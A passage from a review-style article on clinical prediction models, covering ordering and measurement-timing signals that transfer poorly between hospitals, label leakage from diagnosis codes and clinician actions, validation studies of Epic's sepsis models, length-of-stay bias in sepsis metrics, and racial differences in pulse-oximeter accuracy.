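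A model that used only this indicator, with risks taken from Boston, would assign a 5.2% risk to 1,899 of the 2,137 intensive-care patients in Memphis, but 11.2% of those 1,899 went on to need vasopressors. In total it would predict about 134 cases, and there were 265. Its AUROC would fall from 0.61 to 0.55. Ignoring the indicator is the same as multiplying the odds by 1. For a missing lactate, that is much closer to the Memphis multiplier than Boston's 0.42 is.

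These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not come from the fitted models, which used many indicators and how recent each measurement was. Some of the lactate tests may have followed the start of vasopressors, since the count covers a full day and the drugs could begin after six hours. The example also understates the problem, because a missing lactate goes with lower risk in both cities, so this indicator alone would still rank Memphis patients somewhat better than chance. The Boston indicator-only models often ranked them no better than chance, probably because other indicators reversed direction between the two cities.

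A lactate result can add information even when the order itself is informative. Agniel and colleagues found that lactate was one of the tests whose results predicted survival better than their timing did.

### How far the remedy can be trusted

For models trained in Memphis, ignoring the indicators brought no clear benefit, and the full combined models typically did best. This is probably because the indicators were most predictive in Boston, so there was more local practice to adjust for. The method should also do harm wherever ordering habits are similar, because it discards useful information. To choose a version, a hospital would have to know how its ordering habits compare with those at the training site, or test both versions on its own patients.

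The evidence for the remedy comes from one post hoc analysis of one hospital system in each city. Black patients made up 9.5% of the Boston cohort and more than half of the Memphis cohort, the Boston patients were more severely ill, and the two datasets were several years apart. These other differences between the cities could affect how well any model transfers, but they do not easily explain why two models with the same inputs at prediction time performed differently.

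A more common recommendation is to remove such inputs before training. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes a method by Bellamy and colleagues that uses expert knowledge to identify and remove inputs that are both associated with the outcome and specific to a site. The Boston results are a reason for caution, because removing the indicators before fitting left their influence in the physiological coefficients, and removing them after fitting often worked better.

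*I-SPEC* (2020) requires users to list the inputs whose relation to the rest of the data may change between hospitals, such as the time of day of laboratory tests. It then searches for a model that predicts intensive-care death and is stable under those changes. The shift in its test was simulated, so it was easier to list in advance than real ordering habits are. Morning tests were associated with death at one hospital, night tests at another, and timing was uninformative at a third.

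Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, also use the ordering process during training, but in a neural network. Their model learns to predict survival, when the next laboratory tests will be done, and which tests they will be. They trained it on MIMIC-III patients admitted on weekdays and tested it on weekend admissions, when staff order fewer tests for patients who go on to do well. Models that ignored the ordering process did worse and transferred less well. This agrees with the Boston finding that leaving ordering information out of training does not make a model neutral. But a weekend at the same hospital is a much smaller change than a move to Memphis, and the mathematical argument for the method assumes very small changes. The network also still receives the indicators when it predicts.

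Results from other intensive-care data are also mixed. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, found that adding indicators raised AUROC by 1.2% to 7.7% in three tasks where the model was given a patient's whole record. One was a sepsis task with test patients from a different hospital system, so indicators can sometimes transfer. But when the model predicted sepsis hour by hour at that second system, the version without indicators had the higher AUROC, by 0.9%. The indicators led to earlier detection but also more false alarms.

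The whole-record task is easier, partly because the record includes tests that doctors ordered after they suspected sepsis, a form of leakage discussed later. Two hospital systems are too few to show how often ordering signals transfer. Pike examined this question in 2026 across 204 hospitals.

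## Measurement timing as a predictor of death across 204 hospitals

A comparison of two cities can show that an ordering signal fails somewhere, but not how often. In October 2026, Pike tested a related signal, the timing and frequency of measurements, on patients from 204 hospitals. The models use data from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. All the patients were adults still in intensive care at 48 hours, so the results do not apply to people who died or left the unit sooner.

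Pike trained the main models on 7,762 MetaVision patients in MIMIC-III and tested them, without refitting, on 21,682 MIMIC-IV patients and 43,878 eICU patients. The MIMIC-IV patients came from the same Boston hospital, but their stays began in 2013 or later, after the period that overlaps with MIMIC-III. Death rates were similar, at 12.9% among the MIMIC-III patients, 13.7% among the MIMIC-IV patients and 12.3% among the eICU patients.

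### Snapshots, trajectories and timing

Pike gave the models a series of input sets, each adding to the previous one. The counts below are for the versions that work in both MIMIC and eICU.

| Model | Inputs | What the set adds |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot (R1) | 41 | Fixed patient details, the latest recorded values, urine output |
| Trajectory (R2) | 325 | Summaries of severity, trend and variability over the 48 hours |
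| Timing (R3) | 500 | How often and when staff took measurements |

Suppose two patients both have a creatinine of 2.0 at 48 hours (creatinine rises when the kidneys fail), but one has risen from 1.0 and the other has fallen from 4.0. The snapshot model receives the same creatinine value for both, while the trajectory model can distinguish them. If two patients had the same rise, but staff tested one twice and the other eight times, the timing model would also have the number of tests.

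The difference in log loss between neighbouring models estimates how much each added set of inputs contributes as a whole. This difference cannot be assigned to any single input, because adding inputs also changes how the model uses the ones it already had.

The trajectory inputs reflect physiology but also, in part, how often patients were measured, because the highest of twenty heart rates will usually exceed the highest of five. Pike also had to leave out the Glasgow coma scale, because the databases code it differently. Without such a strong predictor, the other inputs may have contributed more.

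### Results in Boston and in eICU

| Model trained on MetaVision | Log loss, Boston | AUROC, Boston | Log loss, eICU | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.2979 | 0.8486 | 0.3087 | 0.7905 |
| Trajectory | 0.2843 | 0.8704 | 0.2943 | 0.8192 |
| Timing | 0.2787 | 0.8759 | 0.2953 | 0.8179 |

Trajectories lowered log loss by about the same amount in Boston (0.01355) and eICU (0.01446). The trajectory model beat the snapshot model in 76% of the 204 hospitals, and in 91% of the 79 that had at least 100 patients, 20 deaths and 20 survivors.

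Timing lowered log loss by a further 0.00564 in Boston. In eICU it raised log loss by 0.00106 (95% confidence interval −0.00087 to +0.00355), so the data are compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

These differences are small, especially the one in eICU. Out of 10,000 pairs of one eICU patient who died and one who survived, the trajectory model ranks 8,192 correctly and the timing model 8,179. Based on log loss, the timing model assigned the average patient's actual outcome about 0.1% less probability than the trajectory model did in eICU and about 0.6% more in Boston, in relative terms.

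The result is worse for timing when every hospital counts equally. Log loss then rises by 0.00341, and the interval (0.00039 to 0.00644) excludes zero. This figure is closer to the expected result at a randomly chosen hospital, while the patient-weighted figure describes the average patient. The gap between the two means that the timing inputs gave worse results, on average, at smaller hospitals. The timing model beat the trajectory model in 57% of the 79 larger hospitals but in 48% of all 204. Results for any one small hospital are mostly noise, since it may have had only a few deaths.

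Whether the timing model beats the trajectory model in eICU also depends on which Boston patients are in the training set. When Pike refitted the models on 30 random resamples of the MetaVision cohort, the timing model beat the trajectory model 11 times, while the trajectory model beat the snapshot model all 30 times.

The timing model's AUROC dropped by 0.058 between Boston and eICU. Most of that drop must have causes other than the timing inputs, because the snapshot model also dropped by 0.058 and the trajectory model by 0.051, and neither had those inputs. Without these two models for comparison, a researcher might well have blamed the timing inputs.

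The timing signal was fairly durable within the Boston hospital. It still helped predict death in the later MIMIC-IV patients, and the pattern was similar when Pike trained models on 12,518 patients recorded in CareVue and tested them on patients recorded in MetaVision, the software that replaced it in 2008. The signal therefore seems to depend more on the hospital than on its software, at least when the inputs from the two systems are matched.

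### Removing and re-timing measurements

Hospitals differ in many ways, so Pike also changed the measurements while keeping the patients the same. In the simplest experiment, Pike deleted measurements at random until half or a quarter remained, recalculated every input from those, and ran the existing models again. Values recorded on admission were left unchanged.

Thinning changes both the number and timing of measurements. To separate the two, Pike kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements in three ways: at random, favouring the most recent, or spread across the 48 hours. Each patient had the same number of measurements in all three versions. In another test, Pike deleted every measurement from the final 12 hours, as if charting had stopped, and compared this with deleting the same number at random.

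The table shows the effect on log loss for models trained on MetaVision and tested in eICU.

| Change to the record, with the number of measurements held constant | Trajectory model | Timing model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across the 48 hours instead of random | −0.00721 | −0.04324 |
| Final 12 hours missing instead of random gaps | +0.00708 | +0.03170 |

The timing model was several times as sensitive in both tests. Keeping the most recent measurements instead of random ones also helped it considerably but did not help the trajectory model. These effects are far larger than the 0.00564 gain from timing inputs in Boston, so a change in charting could worsen a hospital's predictions by much more than timing inputs would improve them.

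A rough calculation suggests why random deletion is so damaging. A heart rate charted every hour for 48 hours gives 48 values. Keeping 12 of them at even intervals leaves one every four hours. Keeping 12 at random typically leaves at least one gap of around ten hours, and the last value may be several hours old. In the training data, a long gap probably meant that nobody was worried about the patient or that something unusual was happening. Gaps created by random deletion are unrelated to the patient's condition, but the model still adjusts its risk estimate in response to them.

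This is good evidence that the models use measurement timing, but it is not perfect, because choosing different measurements also changes the physiological information. Removing the last 12 hours of a record removes the patient's latest blood pressures as well as the fact that someone took them. However, the trajectory model lost the same physiological information, and its performance fell much less.

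The deletions were also artificial because they were random. Staff who measured less often would probably keep watching the patients who worried them, so a real cut in monitoring could do less damage, or a different kind of damage.

### Adapting a model to sparser records

Pike next tested whether a model could recover from such changes, training on some eICU hospitals and testing on others. On complete records, timing inputs lowered log loss by 0.00402, so they can be useful across hospitals.

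The table shows the log loss of the timing model minus that of the trajectory model. A negative number means that timing inputs helped.

| Records at the test hospitals | Trained on complete records | Recalibrated on matching records | Retrained on matching records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.00402 | – | – |
| Half of measurements kept | −0.00067 | −0.00228 | −0.00375 |
| A quarter kept | +0.00497 | −0.00021 | −0.00413 |
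| Final 12 hours missing | +0.01795 | +0.00778 | – |

Without adaptation, the benefit of timing inputs almost disappeared when half the measurements were removed, and the inputs made predictions worse when three-quarters were removed. Retraining on records thinned in the same way fully restored the benefit. The sparser records therefore still contained a usable timing signal, and the problem was the mismatch between training and use. This makes sense for random thinning, because closely watched patients still have more measurements than others.

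On complete records, retraining the timing model with half the measurements raised its log loss by 0.00354, which nearly cancels the benefit of including timing inputs. Retraining with a quarter of the measurements raised it by 0.01753. A hospital that retrained its model while short of staff would have to retrain it again after returning to full charting.

Recalibration takes less work because it adjusts the model's output without changing the model. It replaces each predicted log-odds *x* (the logarithm of the odds) with *a* + *bx*, where *a* and *b* are estimated from local patients. This corrects risks that are too high, too low or too extreme, but doesn't change the ranking of patients if *b* is positive. With half the measurements, recalibration recovered a good part of the benefit. With a quarter, the timing and trajectory models performed about equally well. With the final 12 hours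 missing, recalibration more than halved the harm, but the timing model was still clearly behind, presumably because it now ranked some patients wrongly.

A hospital could also combine two models. Pike tried this with the trajectory and timing models from Boston, using 10,909 further eICU patients to set the weight on each. The combination's log loss was lower than that of the recalibrated timing model alone, by 0.00301 on complete records and by 0.00929 when a quarter of the measurements remained. The weight on the timing model fell from 0.498 on complete records to 0.257 with half of the measurements and 0.091 with a quarter.

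The weight of 0.498 is a little surprising because the Boston timing model had shown no advantage in eICU. The model apparently still added useful information there, although averaging two imperfect models often helps anyway.

These results are close to a best case because the records used for retraining or recalibration had been thinned in the same way as the test records. A real hospital would have to estimate how its charting had changed, probably from fewer patients. The 10,909 patients used for the combined model also came from the same group of hospitals as the test patients. A hospital with no outcome data of its own could do none of this and, based on these results, would be safer with the trajectory model.

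### Why the benefit transferred in only one direction

Pike then reversed the test, training on eICU and testing in Boston. The table shows how much adding timing inputs changed log loss.

| Trained on | Tested on | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| MetaVision, 7,762 patients | MIMIC-IV, same hospital | −0.00564 |
| MetaVision, 7,762 patients | eICU | +0.00106 |
| eICU, all patients | MetaVision | −0.00541 |
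| eICU, all patients | MIMIC-IV | −0.00381 |
| eICU, 7,762 patients | MetaVision | −0.00844 |
| eICU, 7,762 patients | MIMIC-IV | −0.00202 |

Timing inputs helped models trained on eICU when they were tested in Boston, but had no clear benefit for models trained in Boston and tested on eICU. The amount of data does not explain this difference. The benefit in Boston remained when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, with the same death rate as the MetaVision cohort. Enlarging the Boston training set by adding the MIMIC-IV patients to the MetaVision ones still produced no clear benefit in eICU. The result from the smaller eICU set also rules out a simple form of overfitting, in which 7,762 patients are too few to support 175 more inputs.

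Pike's suggested explanation is that a training set from many hospitals contains many measurement practices. If the reduced eICU sample was spread over all the hospitals, it averaged fewer than 40 patients per hospital, about five of whom died. Five deaths are too few for a model to learn much about one hospital's protocols, but it can learn patterns that recur in most hospitals, such as more frequent testing of patients who are getting worse, and those patterns also hold in Boston. A model trained only in Boston learns both the common patterns and the local ones. In eICU, the local patterns would then offset the gain from the common ones, which would fit both the result near zero and the wide variation between hospitals.

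This seems the most likely explanation, but the study cannot confirm it.

MIMIC and eICU also differ in their patients, clinical practices and variable definitions, and Pike says that the effect of having many hospitals cannot be separated from these differences. Counts of heart-rate measurements may not be comparable either, because eICU includes monitor data recorded every five minutes, while MIMIC's heart rates are charted hourly. However, transfer suffered in only one direction, and a mismatch of this kind should hurt it in both.

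Pike ran the reverse tests after seeing the main results. A more direct test would keep the number and type of patients constant and vary only the number of hospitals they came from. Pike also proposes comparing hospitals whose monitoring practices are known to differ, which could show which aspects of timing matter most. (The mortality benchmark discussed later has more general evidence on training with many hospitals.)

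The eICU result is weak, but not as poor as the one in Memphis, where Boston's ordering indicators, used alone, often ranked patients no better than chance. Pike's timing inputs were always added to several hundred physiological ones, which limits how much they could harm the predictions. An average over 204 hospitals can also obscure greater harm at some of them.

### Two other studies from 2026

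Pike cites two other recent studies of such inputs. *Observation-process features are associated with larger domain shift in sepsis mortality prediction* (Yamamoto, Wu and colleagues, medRxiv preprint, 2026) used MIMIC-IV and eICU. According to Pike, it found that observation patterns made models of death from sepsis transfer less well. *From predictive signal to deployable value* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, International Journal of Medical Informatics, 2026) studied acute kidney injury in intensive care. Pike reports that it found such inputs added little value beyond trajectories.

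All three studies give reasons to doubt that timing inputs are worth including in a model that will be moved between hospitals. Yamamoto and colleagues' conclusion is the more negative on transfer, and it is closer to Pike's result with hospitals weighted equally than to Pike's patient-weighted result. Zou and colleagues' finding is harder to reconcile with the gains Pike measured in Boston and within eICU, though those gains were small enough that another researcher might reasonably call them "little". The outcomes also differ, and timing may predict a failing kidney less well than it predicts death.

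Pike is the most optimistic of the three about a remedy, arguing that the weakness may lie in how researchers train and adapt the models rather than in the timing inputs. Results from the eICU-trained models support that view. Yamamoto and colleagues also found poor transfer, but they used the same two public databases as Pike, so their result confirms Pike's less strongly than one from new hospitals would.

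## Diagnosis codes and clinicians' suspicion as hidden answers

Pike's timing inputs were all in the record by the 48th hour, when the models made their predictions. Some published models, however, use inputs that did not exist at the time of the prediction, a problem known as label leakage. For example, some predict death during a stay from diagnosis codes, which coders assign after the stay ends.

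An order for a blood culture is already in the record when the model runs, so the model can use it without relying on future information. But doctors usually order the test because they suspect an infection, so a model that relies on the order may score well without giving them any new information.

### Predicting death from codes alone

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well diagnosis codes alone predict death in hospital. They took 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death, and trained three standard models to predict those deaths. The models used only the diagnosis codes from the same admission, without vital signs, laboratory results, drugs or the patient's age.

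On patients held out for testing, the AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another) and 0.971 for a random forest. According to the researchers, these results are better than those of published models that used the same data and many more inputs.

The table shows some of the codes with the largest effects in the logistic regression. The odds ratio is the number by which a code multiplies the odds of death. The last column shows the resulting predicted risk for a patient whose other codes imply a risk of 2%.

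| Diagnosis code | Odds ratio | A 2% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 89% |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 82% |
| Brain death | 113 | 70% |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 67% |
| Transient visual loss | 96 | 66% |
| Acute maxillary sinusitis | 37 | 43% |

Brain death is practically the outcome itself, and a palliative-care code often means that staff already expected the patient to die. Sinusitis and visual loss are harder to explain. They are probably rare codes that happened to occur more often among patients who died. Some estimates are very imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for deep coma runs from 29 to 5,284.

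Ramadan and colleagues reviewed the 100 prediction studies using MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV that had the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, despite warnings against this in the documentation of both databases.

The review did not measure how much the 37 studies gained from the codes, and the gain probably varied a lot. Doctors know about diabetes or a broken leg when the patient arrives, so those codes add little new information. The nine code-based inputs in *AI Gone Astray*, for instance, added almost nothing on a random split. Leakage is a much bigger problem in a model that predicts death from the full list of codes.

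Hospitals also flag which diagnoses were present on admission, but coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes, so it is hindsight too. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, and so are time-stamped entries from a problem list (the clinicians' running list of a patient's conditions). MIMIC has no problem-list codes and no time stamps for its diagnoses. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that developers use only data the record system had stored by the time of the prediction, and that articles state when each type of input became available.

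Careful time-stamping can remove this kind of hindsight, but *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that a "no time machine" rule is not enough to avoid leakage. For example, a clinician's order can reveal a suspected diagnosis even if it was placed before the prediction was made.

### Predictions from clinicians' actions

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict outcomes from administrative data and a record of what staff did. They used 42,896,026 hospital stays of more than one day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The inputs were demographic details, facts known at admission, and itemised charges from the first day.

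For one patient with a heart attack, the charges included an electrocardiogram, two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), aspirin, heparin and a bed with heart monitoring. The model had no laboratory values, vital signs or notes, so it could learn that staff had tested troponin but not the result.

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full-record benchmark |
|---|---|---|
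| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The benchmark comes from an earlier study of 216,221 patients at two hospitals, so the comparison is only rough. The charge-based models also used data from a shorter period. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, they used half an hour of charges, whereas the benchmark always used 24 hours of data.

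Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with full records may get much of their performance by "looking over clinician's shoulders". Their results make this plausible by showing that staff actions contain a great deal of information about outcomes, but they do not establish that a model with access to blood results relies on the actions instead. Sicker patients have both worse results and more tests, so a model could make similar predictions from either. The researchers also validated their models on a random sample of stays, so the study does not show whether the charges, like the measurement indicators from Boston, would lose their value at a new hospital.

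Some evidence suggests that the meaning of a clinician's action depends on its context. A model trained only on heart-attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the general model, which was trained on far more data. A troponin test is probably less informative about a patient already known to have had a heart attack than about one with unexplained chest pain.

The researchers also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. The result is normal, which reassures the doctor, but the model still assigns a high risk because the doctor ordered the test. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, the model receives data unlike the data it was trained on.

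### Epic's first sepsis model

The best-studied case of this problem is Epic's first sepsis model, a commercial product that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic trained it on data from three health care organisations, not on MIMIC. The model is a logistic regression that updates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the patients an alert was most likely to help.

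Lasko and colleagues noted that part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, according to a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. However, the Michigan result is not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65.

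These evaluations ended when a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors often order tests or treatment earlier. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture came before the sepsis criteria were met in 84.8% of cases. They then evaluated the model three times, using each patient's highest score within the period allowed.

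| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 suggests that the model had been relying on signs of doctors' suspicion, such as antibiotics, which were among its inputs. But the model also had less data earlier in the stay. Records contained a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment planning and 79 when patients met the criteria.

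To separate these explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, about 0.06 more, and that difference is a rough estimate of how much it lost through its dependence on staff actions. The true figure could be higher, because worried nurses take more measurements and the simple model may also have benefited from their suspicion.

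The Epic model's AUROC also varied with the kind of order, from 0.61 before the first order for fluids to 0.53 before the first blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect infection. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had reported benefits from using the same model in different workflows. Such benefits are possible, because an alert can prompt a colleague who has not seen the order, but they are not evidence that the model detects sepsis before doctors do.

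### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each adapted the model to their own data. They repeated the test against clinicians' recognition of sepsis, which they dated from the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The last column gives the median time between a correct alert and that order.

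| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before recognition | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The small drops are good evidence that this version does not depend mainly on the orders. This version also outperformed the original on the same patients at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at these sites, so the performance of both versions depends heavily on the hospital and the sepsis definition.

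The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected could not count as a case. The alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of those orders, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change. The model also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases. Most alerts were false, and staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

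Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the influence of alerts by running the model silently across 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham. Its AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall when they kept only predictions made before blood cultures or antibiotics. However, this restriction removed very little, because their main definition dated sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic.

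At Mass General Brigham, keeping only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. This is hard to reconcile with the results at the four other health systems, where the same restriction lowered it by at most 0.02. At Mass General Brigham, the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise when the outcome is more common, went up from 0.24 to 0.38, so the remaining patients probably had sepsis more often. The 0.89 and the 0.75 may therefore come from rather different groups of patients.

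### Scoring a model only before recognition

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of this test in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. Evaluators first decide which patients, outcome and stage of care the model is for. Then, before seeing any results, they choose a recorded event as a sign that clinicians have recognised the problem, and they score only predictions made before that event.

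The result depends on which sign of clinicians' suspicion the analysis uses. A note that mentions suspicion may come early, but doctors write such notes inconsistently. A diagnostic order has a clear time, but it may be part of a routine protocol. Treatment usually starts later, and a diagnosis code may follow days after that. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with other plausible signs and explaining how it handles patients who have none.

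An acknowledged limit of the test is that clinicians may be suspicious before they write anything down. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may check blood pressure more often an hour before anyone orders a culture, and the model receives those extra readings. A good score therefore shows that the model can predict before the chosen sign, though someone may already have been worried by then.

*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read case histories based on eight real sepsis patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria for Sepsis-3, the current consensus definition. Readers of a written case may be quicker to suspect sepsis than staff on a busy ward, but the survey suggests that a model can flag sepsis several hours before a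 patient meets the formal criteria and still do so later than doctors would have started treatment.

Yang and colleagues also warn against using the drop in performance to measure how much the model depends on clinicians. Excluding later predictions changes which patients remain, how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model must predict. The comparison model at Michigan addressed part of this problem.

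A developer who claims that a model *recognises* deterioration before staff do would also need independent reviewers to read the record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether it already showed deterioration. Suppose they answer no for 6 am and yes for 10 am, and a doctor orders a lactate test at 2 pm. An alert at 11 am would count as recognition three hours before the order. An alert at 5 am would be a forecast, and one at 8 am could be either, because the deterioration became visible at some point between 6 and 10 am.

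This would be expensive, and no patient data supports the proposal yet. It is also unnecessary for some uses. A model that ranks patients whom doctors are already investigating can reasonably use the doctors' orders, as long as the hospital does not present it as an early warning.

### How length of stay distorts sepsis scores

Many of these evaluations represent each patient by the highest score before sepsis or discharge, so patients observed for longer have more chances of a high score. Suppose a useless model gives every patient an independent random score each hour. If a septic patient has *n* scores and another patient has *m*, each of the *n* + *m* scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the septic patient ranks higher with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). With 10 hours for septic patients and 40 for the others, the AUROC is 0.20, and with the numbers reversed it is 0.80. Real scores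 change slowly from hour to hour, so the distortion is much smaller but works the same way.

This may help explain why the first Epic model scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Septic patients at Michigan met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, and the first order usually came sooner. The other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours and probably had far longer to reach a high score. The simple comparison model had the same disadvantage, so the difference between the two models' scores is more informative than the 0.47 itself.

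*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV to predict sepsis within six hours and applied it unchanged to 40,132 stays in eight Berlin intensive-care units. Across all hourly predictions, the AUROC was 0.84 in MIMIC-IV and 0.67 in Berlin. Some of that drop may come from the definition of sepsis, because the Berlin data had no microbiology and the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

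They then corrected for length of stay by giving each patient without sepsis an artificial end time taken from a randomly chosen septic patient. The table shows how this matching changed the AUROC.

| Method of scoring | Change in MIMIC-IV | Change in Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Every hourly prediction | −0.06 | Minimal |
| One prediction, six hours before the end time | −0.14 | Minimal |
| Highest score during the stay | +0.04 | +0.08 |

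Without matching, the single prediction looked too good in MIMIC-IV because the end time for most patients without sepsis was their discharge. Patients about to leave are usually stable and easy to tell apart from those about to develop sepsis. The highest score looked too poor because patients without sepsis tended to be observed for longer. The researchers prefer hourly scoring because it is closest to how a hospital would use the model, though matching affected its results too.

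The bias can also favour a model. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the updated Epic model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area. Many were short emergency visits, and patients without sepsis stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score, taking septic patients' scores from the eight hours before onset. It averaged 0.62 when they instead evaluated hourly predictions of whether sepsis would begin in the next eight hours, and the number of false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24.

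Hourly scoring is fairer but also harder, so length of stay does not explain the whole difference. At the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored every prediction with a 12-hour horizon. It was 0.80 to 0.90 when they used only scores from before recognition, but that test took the highest score from each visit, and they did not repeat it on individual predictions.

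## Pulse oximeters that read differently by race

A pulse oximeter's error varies with skin colour, so a model that relies on its oxygen saturation readings may work less well for some groups of patients. This can happen even though the readings look more like pure physiology than orders, charges and diagnosis codes, which record what staff did.

### How an oximeter estimates oxygen

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, absorbs less red light and more infrared light when it is carrying oxygen. A pulse oximeter shines both kinds of light through a finger, at wavelengths of about 660 and 940 nanometres. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light reaching the detector pulses. For each wavelength, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, which comes mostly from skin, bone and veins. It divides the red result by the infrared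 one to get a ratio *R*, and converts *R* to an oxygen saturation using a curve that the manufacturer measured in healthy volunteers. A textbook approximation of the curve is 110 − 25*R*, so a ratio of 0.5 gives 97.5% and a ratio of 1 gives 85%.

Skin pigment does not cancel out completely in practice, although in theory it should, because it dims the pulsing and steady parts of the signal equally. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, point out that melanin absorbs red light particularly strongly. This weakens the red signal relative to the noise, so readings should be more scattered in people with darker skin. Readings can also be too high on average if the volunteers used to produce the calibration curve mostly had light skin.

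The reference method is an arterial blood gas test, in which staff draw blood from an artery and a laboratory instrument measures its oxygen saturation. The test is invasive and gives only occasional values, while an oximeter can take readings continuously.

### Hidden hypoxaemia by race

Hypoxaemia means too little oxygen in arterial blood. It is *hidden* when the oximeter shows 88% or more but the true arterial saturation is below 88%. In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) applied this definition to 87,971 hospital encounters. They paired the first blood gas test of each encounter with the closest oximeter reading from the five minutes before it. MIMIC and eICU supplied 51% of the encounters, and two Atlanta hospital systems supplied the rest.

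The table shows how often patients had hidden hypoxaemia at different oximeter readings, and how many patients died in hospital with and without it.

| Patients | All readings | Reading 88–92% | Reading 93–96% | Reading 97–100% | Died, with | Died, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.9% | 22.8% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 26.1% | 15.0% |
| Black | 6.9% | 26.1% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 20.6% | 14.7% |
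| Hispanic | 6.0% | 28.3% | 6.6% | 4.5% | 24.1% | 19.5% |
| Asian | 4.9% | 24.2% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 21.3% | 15.7% |

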